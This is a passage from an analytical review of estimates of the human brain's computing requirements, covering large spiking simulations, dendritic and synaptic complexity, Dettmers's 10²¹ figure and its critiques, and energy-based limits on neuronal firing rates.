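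This 400-billion-fold rise within six years is not a change in the estimate for one task, because Markram's 2012 figure was for a detailed model of cells and his 2018 figure was for molecules. The later figure is close to the roadmap's 10³⁰ for a model that tracks where protein complexes are. It is more than ten trillion times lower than the 10⁴³ for following every molecule separately, which suggests that "molecular simulation" can mean very different things. In the same video, Markram may also have discussed a lower estimate, but the picture was too blurry for Carlsmith to read it.

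Emulation figures of this kind hardly changed the median for 2002 to 2012, but anyone looking for a high number can find many among them.

### Did projects ask for the next machine?

Simulation projects need large computers, so a sceptic might suspect researchers of setting the requirement just beyond current machines to justify buying the next one. If so, their estimates should be perhaps ten to a hundred times the speed of the fastest computer at the time and should rise as computers get faster. The last column below shows how long the fastest computers would take to reach each estimate if their speed grew tenfold every four years.

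| Year | Figure | FLOP/s | Hardware ratio | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 12 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10²² | 10⁷ | 28 |
| 2009 | Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | over 10¹⁸ | over 600 | over 11 |
| 2009 | Modha | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 20 | 5 |
| 2012 | Markram, detailed cells | 10¹⁸ | 60 | 7 |
| 2018 | Markram, molecules | 4 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10¹² | 50 |

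Only Modha's figure and Markram's 2012 figure are in the suspicious range. A requirement that computers will not meet for half a century does not help justify buying the next computer. The figures also did not rise with the hardware. Between 2008 and 2012 the fastest computer became 18 times faster, while three separate sources gave about 10¹⁸, so the ratio of that figure to the fastest computer's speed fell from 1,000 to 60.

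Oddly, Markram's 10¹⁸ is exactly one exaflop, the milestone that supercomputer designers were then working towards, and Waldrop's article links Markram's hopes to computers doubling in power every 18 months until they reached it. Scaling up the Blue Brain column gives a higher number. A Blue Gene about the size of the project's machine ran at roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the column used the machine's full capacity, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ equally detailed neurons would need 10²⁰. Both figures would be higher if the column ran slower than real time.

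If Markram's figure was convenient, it was because a low figure made the goal look achievable on schedule, as with Kurzweil's cut in 2012. It could also have been low for innocent reasons, because Markram may have expected more efficient programs, the column may have used only part of the machine, or Waldrop may have rounded.

The figures in the table come from a roadmap, a technical paper, two pieces of journalism and a video. These sources can't show that anyone chose a figure to win money. That would take something like a grant application or a budget request that used the figure to argue for a particular machine.

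Brain simulations always seem to be at the limit of current computers partly because, as Sandberg and Bostrom observed, researchers choose the size of a model to fit the machine they have and the length of a run to fit how long they are willing to wait. Most of the simulations Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than real brain tissue, which they attributed mainly to research habits. A team with a faster computer will usually add neurons or detail instead of running the old model at full speed. Published simulations would therefore grow with the hardware even if estimates of the brain's computing power stayed the same.

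### Human-scale models on recent computers

A computer first passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in June 2022. If the roadmap's figure for spikes had been right and arithmetic had been the only obstacle, a real-time spiking model of the whole brain should have been possible from then on. Several teams have since simulated nearly as many neurons as the human brain has, or as many, but reaching real-time speed has been much harder.

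*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, with wiring based on brain scans of one co-author. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. Roughly quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time. The usual formula, which counts only spikes that reach synapses, would have predicted a fourfold increase. Much of the running time must therefore go to work the computer does at every step, regardless of how many spikes there are.

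The model is simple for its size. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. A neuron in the model's cortex receives 1,000 connections on average and one in its cerebellum only 100, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the real number can reach 10,000. The model leaves out the time that signals take to travel between neurons, many kinds of ion channel, and the changes in synapses that underlie learning.

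Their run also shows how a simulation can produce an inflated estimate. If each GPU can perform around 10¹³ FLOP/s, a reasonable round number, the whole system could perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying by the slowdown of 65 suggests that running in real time would take 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's corrected figure. But 47.8 trillion synapses, each receiving 7 spikes a second, handle only 3 × 10¹⁴ spikes a second, and updating 86 billion simple neurons every millisecond, at ten operations each, takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The model's arithmetic comes to something like 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thousands of times less than the scaled-up figure. The processors must have spent most of the time waiting for data or doing other bookkeeping.

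*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a model of the same size, says the bottleneck is memory size and the speed of memory access and communication, and explicitly not computation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected almost the reverse. They knew that traffic between processors could slow a simulation, but they thought that storing the brain's connections would be feasible within the foreseeable future and that processing speed was the more serious problem.

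Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran into similar limits in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and it used 1,024 GPUs. They predict that JUPITER, an exascale computer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about as many as the human cortex. They estimated the memory needed for such a large network by having four processors build their shares of it without running it, so the prediction does not show how fast the network would run. For networks of simple neurons spread over many machines, they identify sending spikes between machines as the main bottleneck.

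*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the full scale of a human brain. The simulation used most of LineShine, an exascale machine that was the fastest computer of November 2026. Yutong Lu, the paper's corresponding author, is also LineShine's chief designer, so the run served partly to show what the computer could do.

CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the combined theoretical peak of the processors it used (2.2 × 10¹⁸). That is in line with LineShine's poor result on HPCG. For this kind of work, then, an exascale computer performs more like a machine of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That makes Dettmers's preference for practical speeds look sensible, at least when the question is whether a computer can simulate a brain.

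The speed is low because a spike carries very little information but has to reach thousands of neurons, many of them on other processors. The links between processors work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages in CerebroSim averaged 357 bytes, a size that uses about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way and sent some of them early, while the processors were busy with other work. This made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication methods.

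They also saved memory as Izhikevich had, by regenerating synapses from a random-number generator instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because the synapses in the model never change. Sandberg and Bostrom had called Izhikevich's model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for this reason, because an emulation has to keep the particular connections a particular brain has built up. By that standard, CerebroSim is no closer to an emulation, even though it runs on a far more powerful computer.

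Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took about 49 minutes, but not how many seconds of brain activity it simulated. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how far the simulation was from real time or use its speed to estimate the brain's computing power.

More detailed neurons take far more computing power to simulate. In 2025 an international team used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, supplied the biological data. Dueweke, writing for the institute, puts Fugaku's speed at more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about a fifth of LineShine's. But the mouse model had nearly 10,000 times fewer neurons than CerebroSim, because each neuron had a realistic structure and electrical behaviour.

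Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse simulation, or about 8 × 10⁸ per neuron, compared with 3 × 10⁵ per neuron in their own simulation. At the mouse simulation's rate, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and more to run in real time if the mouse simulation ran slower than that. The Allen Institute's account quotes a researcher who says the result shows that much larger models are "achievable with precision and scale". That may be true, but a model of the human cortex would have about 1,800 times as many neurons as the mouse simulation.

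None of these simulations has tested how much computing power is enough to match what a brain can do. Lu and colleagues compared their model with brain scans. After they adjusted its parameters to fit a resting brain, its simulated scans correlated with the real ones at 0.93. But they did the fitting on a version with 200 million neurons and 100 connections per neuron, which they found produced much the same signals as larger versions. If a model with 430 times fewer neurons fits the scans about as well, the scans can't show that 86 billion neurons are necessary.

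They also used their model to predict how pleasant a volunteer would find a series of pictures. Instead of the pictures, they gave the model activity inferred from scans of the volunteer's visual cortex, let the signals spread, and used a separate statistical model to turn the result into ratings. These correlated with the volunteer's real ratings at 0.575. This is some evidence that the model's wiring carries signals to roughly the right places, but the volunteer's brain did most of the seeing and judging.

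Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists criteria for success. The easiest criterion that involves running a model is to reproduce basic activity, such as the patterns of sleep or wakefulness. The next is to reproduce the full range of human behaviour, including the ability to learn. CerebroSim can't meet this second criterion at any speed, because its synapses are fixed. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists did not yet know enough about how synapses change to model learning across the whole brain.

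## Dendrites and synapses as reasons for higher figures

The largest brain simulations use neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Experiments and detailed models have since given reasons to think that real neurons do more than this, and that synapses have finer settings than on or off. An author who raised a brain estimate because of such findings would have a reason independent of computer hardware. The questions are therefore how much extra computation the findings imply, and whether anyone raised their own published estimate because of them.

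### What dendrites may add

Today's artificial neural networks took their basic unit from the perceptron, a 1950s model that treats a neuron as an adding device, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) explains. In this picture, dendrites are cables that carry inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage around them is high enough. Several inputs that arrive together on one branch can open these channels and set off a dendritic spike, a pulse that may die out in the branch or travel to the cell body and help make it fire. Two inputs on the same branch can therefore have more effect than the same two on different branches.

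The simplest way to include this is to treat each neuron as a small network with two layers. Each branch adds its own inputs and passes the total through a non-linearity, a function such as a threshold whose output is not proportional to its input. The cell body then does the same with the outputs of the branches. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues tested this idea by applying widely varied inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cortex. According to Carlsmith, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the model's response and a single-layer network explained 82%. The extra layer removed two-thirds of the remaining error, but the older single-layer picture had already captured most of the response. The non-linearities in the branches may matter even less with realistic inputs. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues fed a different pyramidal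 cell model with inputs like those in a living animal, and predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy using one non-linearity for the whole dendritic tree.

In 2020, Gidon and colleagues reported a more surprising ability in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found dendritic spikes that are strongest when the input only just passes the threshold and weaken as the input grows. A branch with such spikes can compute "exclusive or", meaning it responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that just adds its inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this, because if each input alone passes the threshold, both together will too. Exclusive or had been the standard textbook example of a problem that needs a network with more than one layer.

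The finding shows what a human neuron could do, but not that the brain uses this ability. Simulating it would also take little extra computation. A response that rises and then falls is still a single non-linearity, which takes perhaps ten operations to compute, and an artificial network can solve exclusive-or with two or three simple units.

In 2017, Moore and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of freely moving rats and found that dendritic spikes were five times as frequent as cell-body spikes during deep sleep, and ten times as frequent while the rats explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, and the researchers thought that dendritic spikes might account for most of neural tissue's energy use. Carlsmith reasons that if this is right, dendritic spikes are probably important for something.

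The researchers' university, UCLA, went further in its press release. It said the brain might have more than 100 times the computational capacity previously thought, because dendrites have nearly 100 times the volume of cell bodies. Like Moravec's step from the retina to the brain, this reasoning assumes that a given volume of tissue does a fixed amount of computing, which the recordings did not test.

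If dendrites spike ten times as often as the cell body, that does not by itself multiply the result of the usual formula by ten either. A spike from the cell body reaches a thousand or more synapses on other neurons, while a dendritic spike stays inside its own cell. A neuron that fires once a second through 1,000 synapses causes 1,000 synaptic events per second. If each of its 100 branches also spikes ten times a second, that adds 1,000 dendritic events. At one operation for each synaptic event and ten for each dendritic event, the number of operations rises elevenfold. It rises by much less if only a few branches spike that often.

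Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's project, proposed a general limit on how much computation dendrites can add. Suppose an addition takes one operation and a non-linearity takes ten. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches then needs 1,010 operations per update. Dividing the inputs among ten branches raises this to 1,120, because each branch needs one non-linearity and one more addition at the cell body. Dendrites form a tree, and a tree cannot have more of these non-linearities than inputs, so the number of operations can rise by at most a factor of about 11. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found this kind of argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

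Amodei's limit applies only if the program processes every input at every step. The usual formula counts operations only when spikes arrive, in which case dendrites can matter much more. With 1,000 inputs that each carry one spike a second, a neuron receives about one spike per millisecond. The table shows how much computation a program needs if it checks the cell body's threshold every millisecond.

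| How the program treats dendrites | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| No branches | 11 | 10¹⁵ |
| 100 branches, updating only the one that receives a spike | 22 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 branches, updating all of them | 1,100 | 10¹⁷ |

The same dendrites can therefore double the estimate or multiply it by a hundred. The right factor is probably in between, because a branch stays excited for a while after a spike arrives, and the program has to keep updating it until the effect fades.

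### A seven-layer network for one neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) provides the strongest evidence for very high estimates. The researchers trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses, recorded its voltage and spikes every millisecond, and looked for a network that could predict both from the same input.

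A network with a single unit was enough to model a neuron that only adds its inputs and fires, as Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* notes. The pyramidal cell needed seven layers of 128 units. That network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage and scored 0.991 for predicting spikes, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

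Most of the difficulty in imitating the model cell came from its NMDA receptors. They let current into a dendrite only when the voltage there is already raised, and they stay open for a long time, so the effect of one input depends on which others arrived nearby and when. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the model cell, a network with one layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

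Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) suggested in an abstract for the first version of their work that cortical pyramidal neurons are "computationally much more powerful than previously assumed". St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, likewise inferred that people who ignored the result would probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains compared with artificial networks.

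Carlsmith converted the result into a figure for the brain, with a calculation that Beniaguev thought looked about right. The network's first layer takes in 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps and feeds 128 units, and each of the other six layers connects 128 units to 128 units over 35 time steps:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps

other layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-and-add steps

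The total is about 9 million multiply-adds for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Elsewhere in his review, Carlsmith rounds this to 10²¹.

Multiplying by 10¹¹ assumes that every neuron is as hard to imitate as one of the largest cells in the cortex. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have about 15 synapses each. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex need such a network, the total falls to 3 × 10²⁰.

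The calculation also counts operations for every synapse in every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. At one spike a second per synapse, only about one of the 1,278 inputs is active in a given millisecond, so a program that skipped the others would do almost no computation in the first layer. The remaining layers would still bring the brain's total to 7 × 10²⁰, so skipping inactive inputs lowers the estimate by less than a factor of three.

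A third assumption is that matching what the brain does requires predicting each neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. In many parts of the brain, only the number of spikes over a longer period may matter, although neuroscientists have not settled this. The figure could also be too low if the rat model leaves out processes that real neurons depend on, such as learning, or if a program would have to imitate neurons more accurately than the network did.

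The most important assumption is that no program could do the same job with less computation. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network's size an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because a smaller network they had not found might work as well, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Their own network already ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model it imitated.

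In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the spikes of a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell at millisecond resolution, using an artificial neuron with a few thousand parameters (adjustable numbers). The earlier kind of network had needed millions. Their neuron has internal memories that fade at different rates, and at each step a small network combines these memories with the new input and updates them. The earlier network has no such memory, so for each prediction it has to go back over the last 35 time steps in every layer.

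If the smaller model has 5,000 parameters and uses each once per millisecond, it needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s. This falls between the figures that Carlsmith's review gives for several other neuron models.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Whole brain, at 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
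| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks several ion currents but has no dendrites | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Spieler and colleagues' neuron, at 5,000 parameters | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed model of a pyramidal cell | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

The programs in the last three rows simulate almost the same behaviour of the same type of cell, but the computation they need differs by a factor of a million. The difference comes from the programs, so none of these figures measures how much a neuron computes. Each figure is enough computation to reproduce the detailed model, and the lowest is the most informative. That figure may fall further, because nobody has shown that a few thousand parameters is the minimum.

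An imitation can also be more capable than the thing it imitates. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether neurons are different by teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one cell could do this, simple models of neurons would clearly be missing something large. Paul Christiano, another adviser on Carlsmith's project, was very sceptical that it could.

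Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In the preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, first posted in December 2024, Aizenbud, Beniaguev, Segev, London and colleagues scored models of neurons from both species by how hard it was for an artificial network to learn their responses. The human neurons were significantly more complex, mainly because their dendrites are larger and branch differently and because their NMDA receptors have stronger effects. This suggests that simulating a human neuron takes more computation. But the score doesn't measure how many operations are needed, and a compact model like Spieler's might account for much of the difference with a few more memory units.

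Comparing a few complicated neurons with many simple ones is more useful for estimating the brain's computing power. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes experiments of this kind with networks of Spieler's neurons. The researchers change the number of memories in each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and then do the reverse. They mainly study how neurons should connect to the senses, and they find that the benefit of a well-matched layout depends on how much each neuron can do. The same method could show whether a network of complicated neurons needs fewer total operations to perform a task than a network of simple ones.

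### Dettmers's estimate, term by term

Several years before the Jerusalem experiment, Tim Dettmers had made dendrites central to an estimate of the brain's computing power. In his 2015 blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, he argued that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations per second. At the rate computers were improving, supercomputers might have reached that by 2037, but he thought a date after 2080 was more realistic.

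Dettmers compared a neuron to a convolutional network, a type of artificial network that slides small filters over an image. He treated the dendrites as one filter and the synapses as another, and multiplied the sizes of the two:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | neurons in the brain |
| 200 | updates per second, taken from an assumed firing rate |
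| 10,000 × 5 | synapses per neuron, each over five time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | branches per dendrite, dendrites per neuron, and five time steps |

The last row multiplies the total by 1,250. Without it, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10¹⁷, so the treatment of dendrites accounts for the whole difference between Dettmers's figure and the usual estimates for a spiking simulation.

The two time factors are hard to reconcile. Dettmers chose five steps because, at 30 steps a second, they cover the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object. But he then assumed that the calculation repeats 200 times a second. With 30 repeats a second, his total would be 1.6 × 10²⁰.

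He also deliberately chose a method that needs a lot of computing. He wrote that brain simulations usually solve the equations for the flow of charge with a simple step-by-step approximation, which takes little computing and reproduces the activity of real neurons well enough. He used convolution instead because programmers can train a convolutional network, and he thought the usual simulations could not form meaningful memories. Spieler's neuron weakens this argument because it updates its state step by step and its parameters come from training.

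The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021). He objected mainly to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches, which counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are not on that branch or even on the same dendrite. Byrnes thought a program could work out what happens at each synapse, combine the results for each branch, and then combine the branches. With Dettmers's numbers, this takes 10,000 + 250 calculations instead of 10,000 × 250, about 240 times fewer.

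Byrnes made a similar objection to the 5 × 5 factor for time. A program doesn't have to compare each of the last five states of a synapse with each of the last five states of a branch. It can store the neuron's present state and update it, which removes most of the factor of 25. Most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping those reduces the computation by another factor of ten or so. Altogether, Byrnes's estimate was about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's.

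Dividing 10²¹ by 50,000 gives 2 × 10¹⁶, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his estimate. He was arguing only that 10²¹ had no good basis, and he deferred to Carlsmith's review for a better number. In a note added in December 2025, he said he no longer supported many details in the post's introduction but had become more confident in the criticism of the calculation.

The calculation for Purkinje cells, the largest neurons in the cerebellum, shows how much Dettmers's estimate depends on multiplying the two filters. He gave the brain 100 million of these cells, each with 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and suggested a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. Putting these numbers into his formula gives 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so about 0.1% of the brain's neurons would account for half of his total. Adding the two filters instead of multiplying them reduces the figure for the same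 cells to about 10¹⁶.

Dettmers treated some uncertainties cautiously and left out many processes he thought important, including the effects of proteins and genes inside the cell. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound. But his list of omissions contains about a dozen reasons for a higher figure and does not mention any reason for a lower one, such as synapses that are silent most of the time. Omitting some things does not make an estimate a lower bound if it counts others far too generously.

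One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the analysis would be much more reasonable for whole brain emulation than for AI. That is fair, since an emulation may need the genes and proteins on Dettmers's list. But Dettmers was writing about machines with human-level ability. He called it arrogant to think programmers could find better algorithms than the brain's, which evolution had optimised under tight limits on energy.

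Dettmers doesn't seem to have revised the number. In a comment about five years after the post, he wrote that his opinion had not changed, and that human-level AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". By then he was arguing mainly from hardware. He thought that heat, the size of atoms and the speed of light would soon stop computers from improving, and that only about two more orders of magnitude were realistic. He returned to the physical limits of computing in a December 2025 post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

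The hardware argument still depends on a high estimate for the brain. The fastest computer of 2020 ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a hundredfold improvement would bring that to 4 × 10¹⁹. That is 25 times too slow if the brain needs 10²¹, but 40,000 times faster than necessary if 10¹⁵ is enough. The lower estimate leaves plenty of room even after allowing for the low speeds that supercomputers reach in practice.

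### Precision and memory at synapses

Research on synapses has also led to claims that the brain is more powerful than anyone thought. Many synapses are on spines, small bulbs that stick out from a dendrite, and larger spines usually have stronger synapses. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used spine size to estimate how many different strengths a synapse can have.

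They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, from electron microscope images. The block measured only 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre but contained 449 synapses. In a few places, one incoming fibre had formed synapses on two spines of the same dendrite. The two synapses in such a pair have received the same signals and sit on the same cell, so they should have reached the same strength. Any difference in their size therefore shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

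Bartol and colleagues found ten pairs in the block and added seven from two other animals. The spines in each pair were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of 8.3%, while the largest spines in the block had 60 times the volume of the smallest. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse could store 4.7 bits.

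Seventeen pairs is a small sample, and later measurements were somewhat lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), three of the same researchers and a new colleague, reanalysed the data from the block with a different statistical method. They found a larger typical variation of 12%, and 24 distinguishable sizes with a standard error of more than five. They put the information at between 4.1 and 4.59 bits.

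Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published measurements from several mammals, including humans. They estimated that a spine's volume or area holds only 2 to 3 bits, while its length holds 4 to 5. Volume is the more relevant measure, because Bartol and colleagues found no sign that the length of a spine's neck is related to the strength of its synapse.

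Announcing the 2024 paper, the Salk Institute (2024) said that the new method accounted for ten times more information storage than researchers had previously assumed. But 4.1 to 4.59 bits is less than five times the one bit that even a simple on/off switch stores, and slightly less than the 4.7 bits that the same laboratory had reported nine years before.

If each synapse holds more bits, a computer simulating the brain needs more memory but no more operations per second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, going from one bit each to 4.7 raises the memory needed from about 12–125 terabytes to 60–600. When a spike arrives, the program still looks up one number and adds it to the neuron's voltage, whether that number has two possible values or 26.

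Precision does affect what kind of addition the computer needs. A standard floating-point number has 32 bits, far more than the measured 4.7, and Carlsmith guesses that eight would be enough. The measurements therefore suggest that brain estimates in ordinary FLOP/s allow for too much precision. With fewer bits, a chip designer could build simpler circuits that do more additions per second for the same money.

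Counting each bit as an operation gives a higher figure if synapses are more precise. Bostrom counted this way in 1998, but he had already allowed five bits per signal, so the later measurements gave him no reason to raise his estimate.

A single spike probably carries much less than 4.7 bits. A synapse often fails to release any chemical when a spike arrives, so its strength shows only in its average effect over many spikes. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten would need about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second, to set its size as precisely as they had observed. Synapses reach this precision through the slow process of learning, so a program might be able to update their strengths far less often than it updates the neuron's voltage.

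Even for memory, giving synapses more possible strengths does not always help. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much a neuron can store if its synapses have only a limited number of strengths. It could store about as much as a neuron whose synapses could take any strength, as long as the number of synapses per neuron stayed below a limit comparable to the numbers in real brains. Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses may therefore be a poor estimate of the brain's memory capacity.

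### Which estimates went up

Four authors in the two main collections made and published more than one estimate for the whole brain, and none raised a central value because of dendrites or synaptic precision. Moravec's increase came from how he scaled up the retina, and Markram's from simulating molecules instead of cells. Kurzweil's estimate went down, and he counted dendrites only towards his separate figure of 10¹⁹ for copying a personality.

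Sarpeshkar's 2010 revision comes closest, because most of the operations he added cover the rise and fall of the signal at a synapse, a real process that simpler estimates leave out. But this process was already known, and his 1997 estimate had no allowance for it that he could have increased.

Dettmers is the clearest example of an author who reached a high figure because of dendrites. He cited experiments from 2013 that had established the importance of dendritic spikes, a reason unrelated to the speed of computers. But his figure, 10²¹, was his first estimate. It was higher than Kurzweil's because Dettmers started from the complexity of the cell and counted operations for every combination of its parts. The experiments he cited had not measured how many operations those combinations require.

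Carlsmith knew of the Jerusalem result in 2020 and kept his best guess at about 10¹⁵. He thought dendrites were probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires, and he took the seven-layer network as a sign of possible hidden complexity. He gave it limited weight because it was a single unpublished study and a smaller network might do the same job. Three years later, Spieler and colleagues found a smaller network that did, using roughly a two-thousandth of the computation.

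## Lower firing rates and the Open Philanthropy review of 2020

Research on dendrites gave authors a reason to count more operations per spike, but research on the brain's energy supply gave them a reason to count far fewer spikes. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom assumed that signals cross an average synapse 100 times a second, and a year later Kurzweil assumed 200. But the average neuron in the human cortex probably fires about once a second or less.

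### What a spike costs

Each spike lets charged atoms leak through the neuron's membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back using ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) added up the ATP that a typical neuron in the human cortex uses and got 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules per spike. About half goes to the spike's effects at the synapses it reaches, and a third goes to carrying the spike along the fibre.

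He then worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford. From brain scans, he calculated that the cortex burns enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, drives the pumps. But the cells need 1.3 × 10²¹ just to maintain their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for pumping after spikes. Pumping accounts for 2.2 × 10⁹ of the molecules each spike uses, and Lennie gave the cortex 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons. AI Impacts sets out the division:

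3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 seconds × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) = 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

The result is sensitive to errors because Lennie calculated the energy available for spikes by subtraction. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10% less energy, the estimated rate would rise by about a third. When he combined several lenient assumptions, such as less reliable synapses and a larger glucose supply, he got 0.94 spikes a second. He calculated that at 1.8 spikes a second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. At 100, its consumption would be 79 times higher than normal.

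Some cortical neurons fire 100 times a second for short periods, but few can do so at once. The energy supply can support only one neuron in 312 firing ten times in a fifth of a second, even if all the others are silent.

The energy supply also limits how far assuming more synapses can raise the estimate, since a spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy. Lennie's figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, which at 0.16 spikes a second would receive 5 × 10¹³ spikes a second in total. Even if only the effects at synapses used energy, the same supply would support only about 10¹⁴ spike arrivals a second, however many synapses there were. Bostrom's numbers imply 5 × 10¹⁶ arrivals a second for the whole brain.

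The cortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so activity elsewhere could raise the total. Most of the other neurons are the cerebellum's granule cells, which have so few synapses each that their total is only about 10¹². The large Purkinje cells have about 10¹³ in total, if Dettmers's numbers are right. If all these synapses received ten spikes a second, they would add about 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second. The new total would be about three times the cortical figure but still hundreds of times below the one implied by Bostrom's numbers.

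Lennie's evidence is clearly independent of computer speeds. He wanted to know how the cortex represents information and why attention is limited, and he derived the low firing rate from glucose consumption and the anatomy of neurons.

### Why recordings had suggested busier neurons

The higher rates are partly explained by how researchers used to choose the neurons they recorded. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, a 2022 review, describes the usual method, in which an experimenter slowly pushed a metal electrode through the cortex until it picked up vigorous spiking. Hundreds of neurons lie within about a twentieth of a millimetre of the tip, so if the experimenter had to search for an active one, most of the neurons along the way must have been quiet.

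Carlsmith reports one estimate that more than 90% of neurons are nearly silent in the cat's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* adds that a small population fires hundreds or thousands of times more often than the rest. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (2008) found a similar pattern in awake rats, where firing rates followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The formula for the brain needs an average that includes the silent neurons, and a sample that favours the few busy ones can greatly overstate that average.

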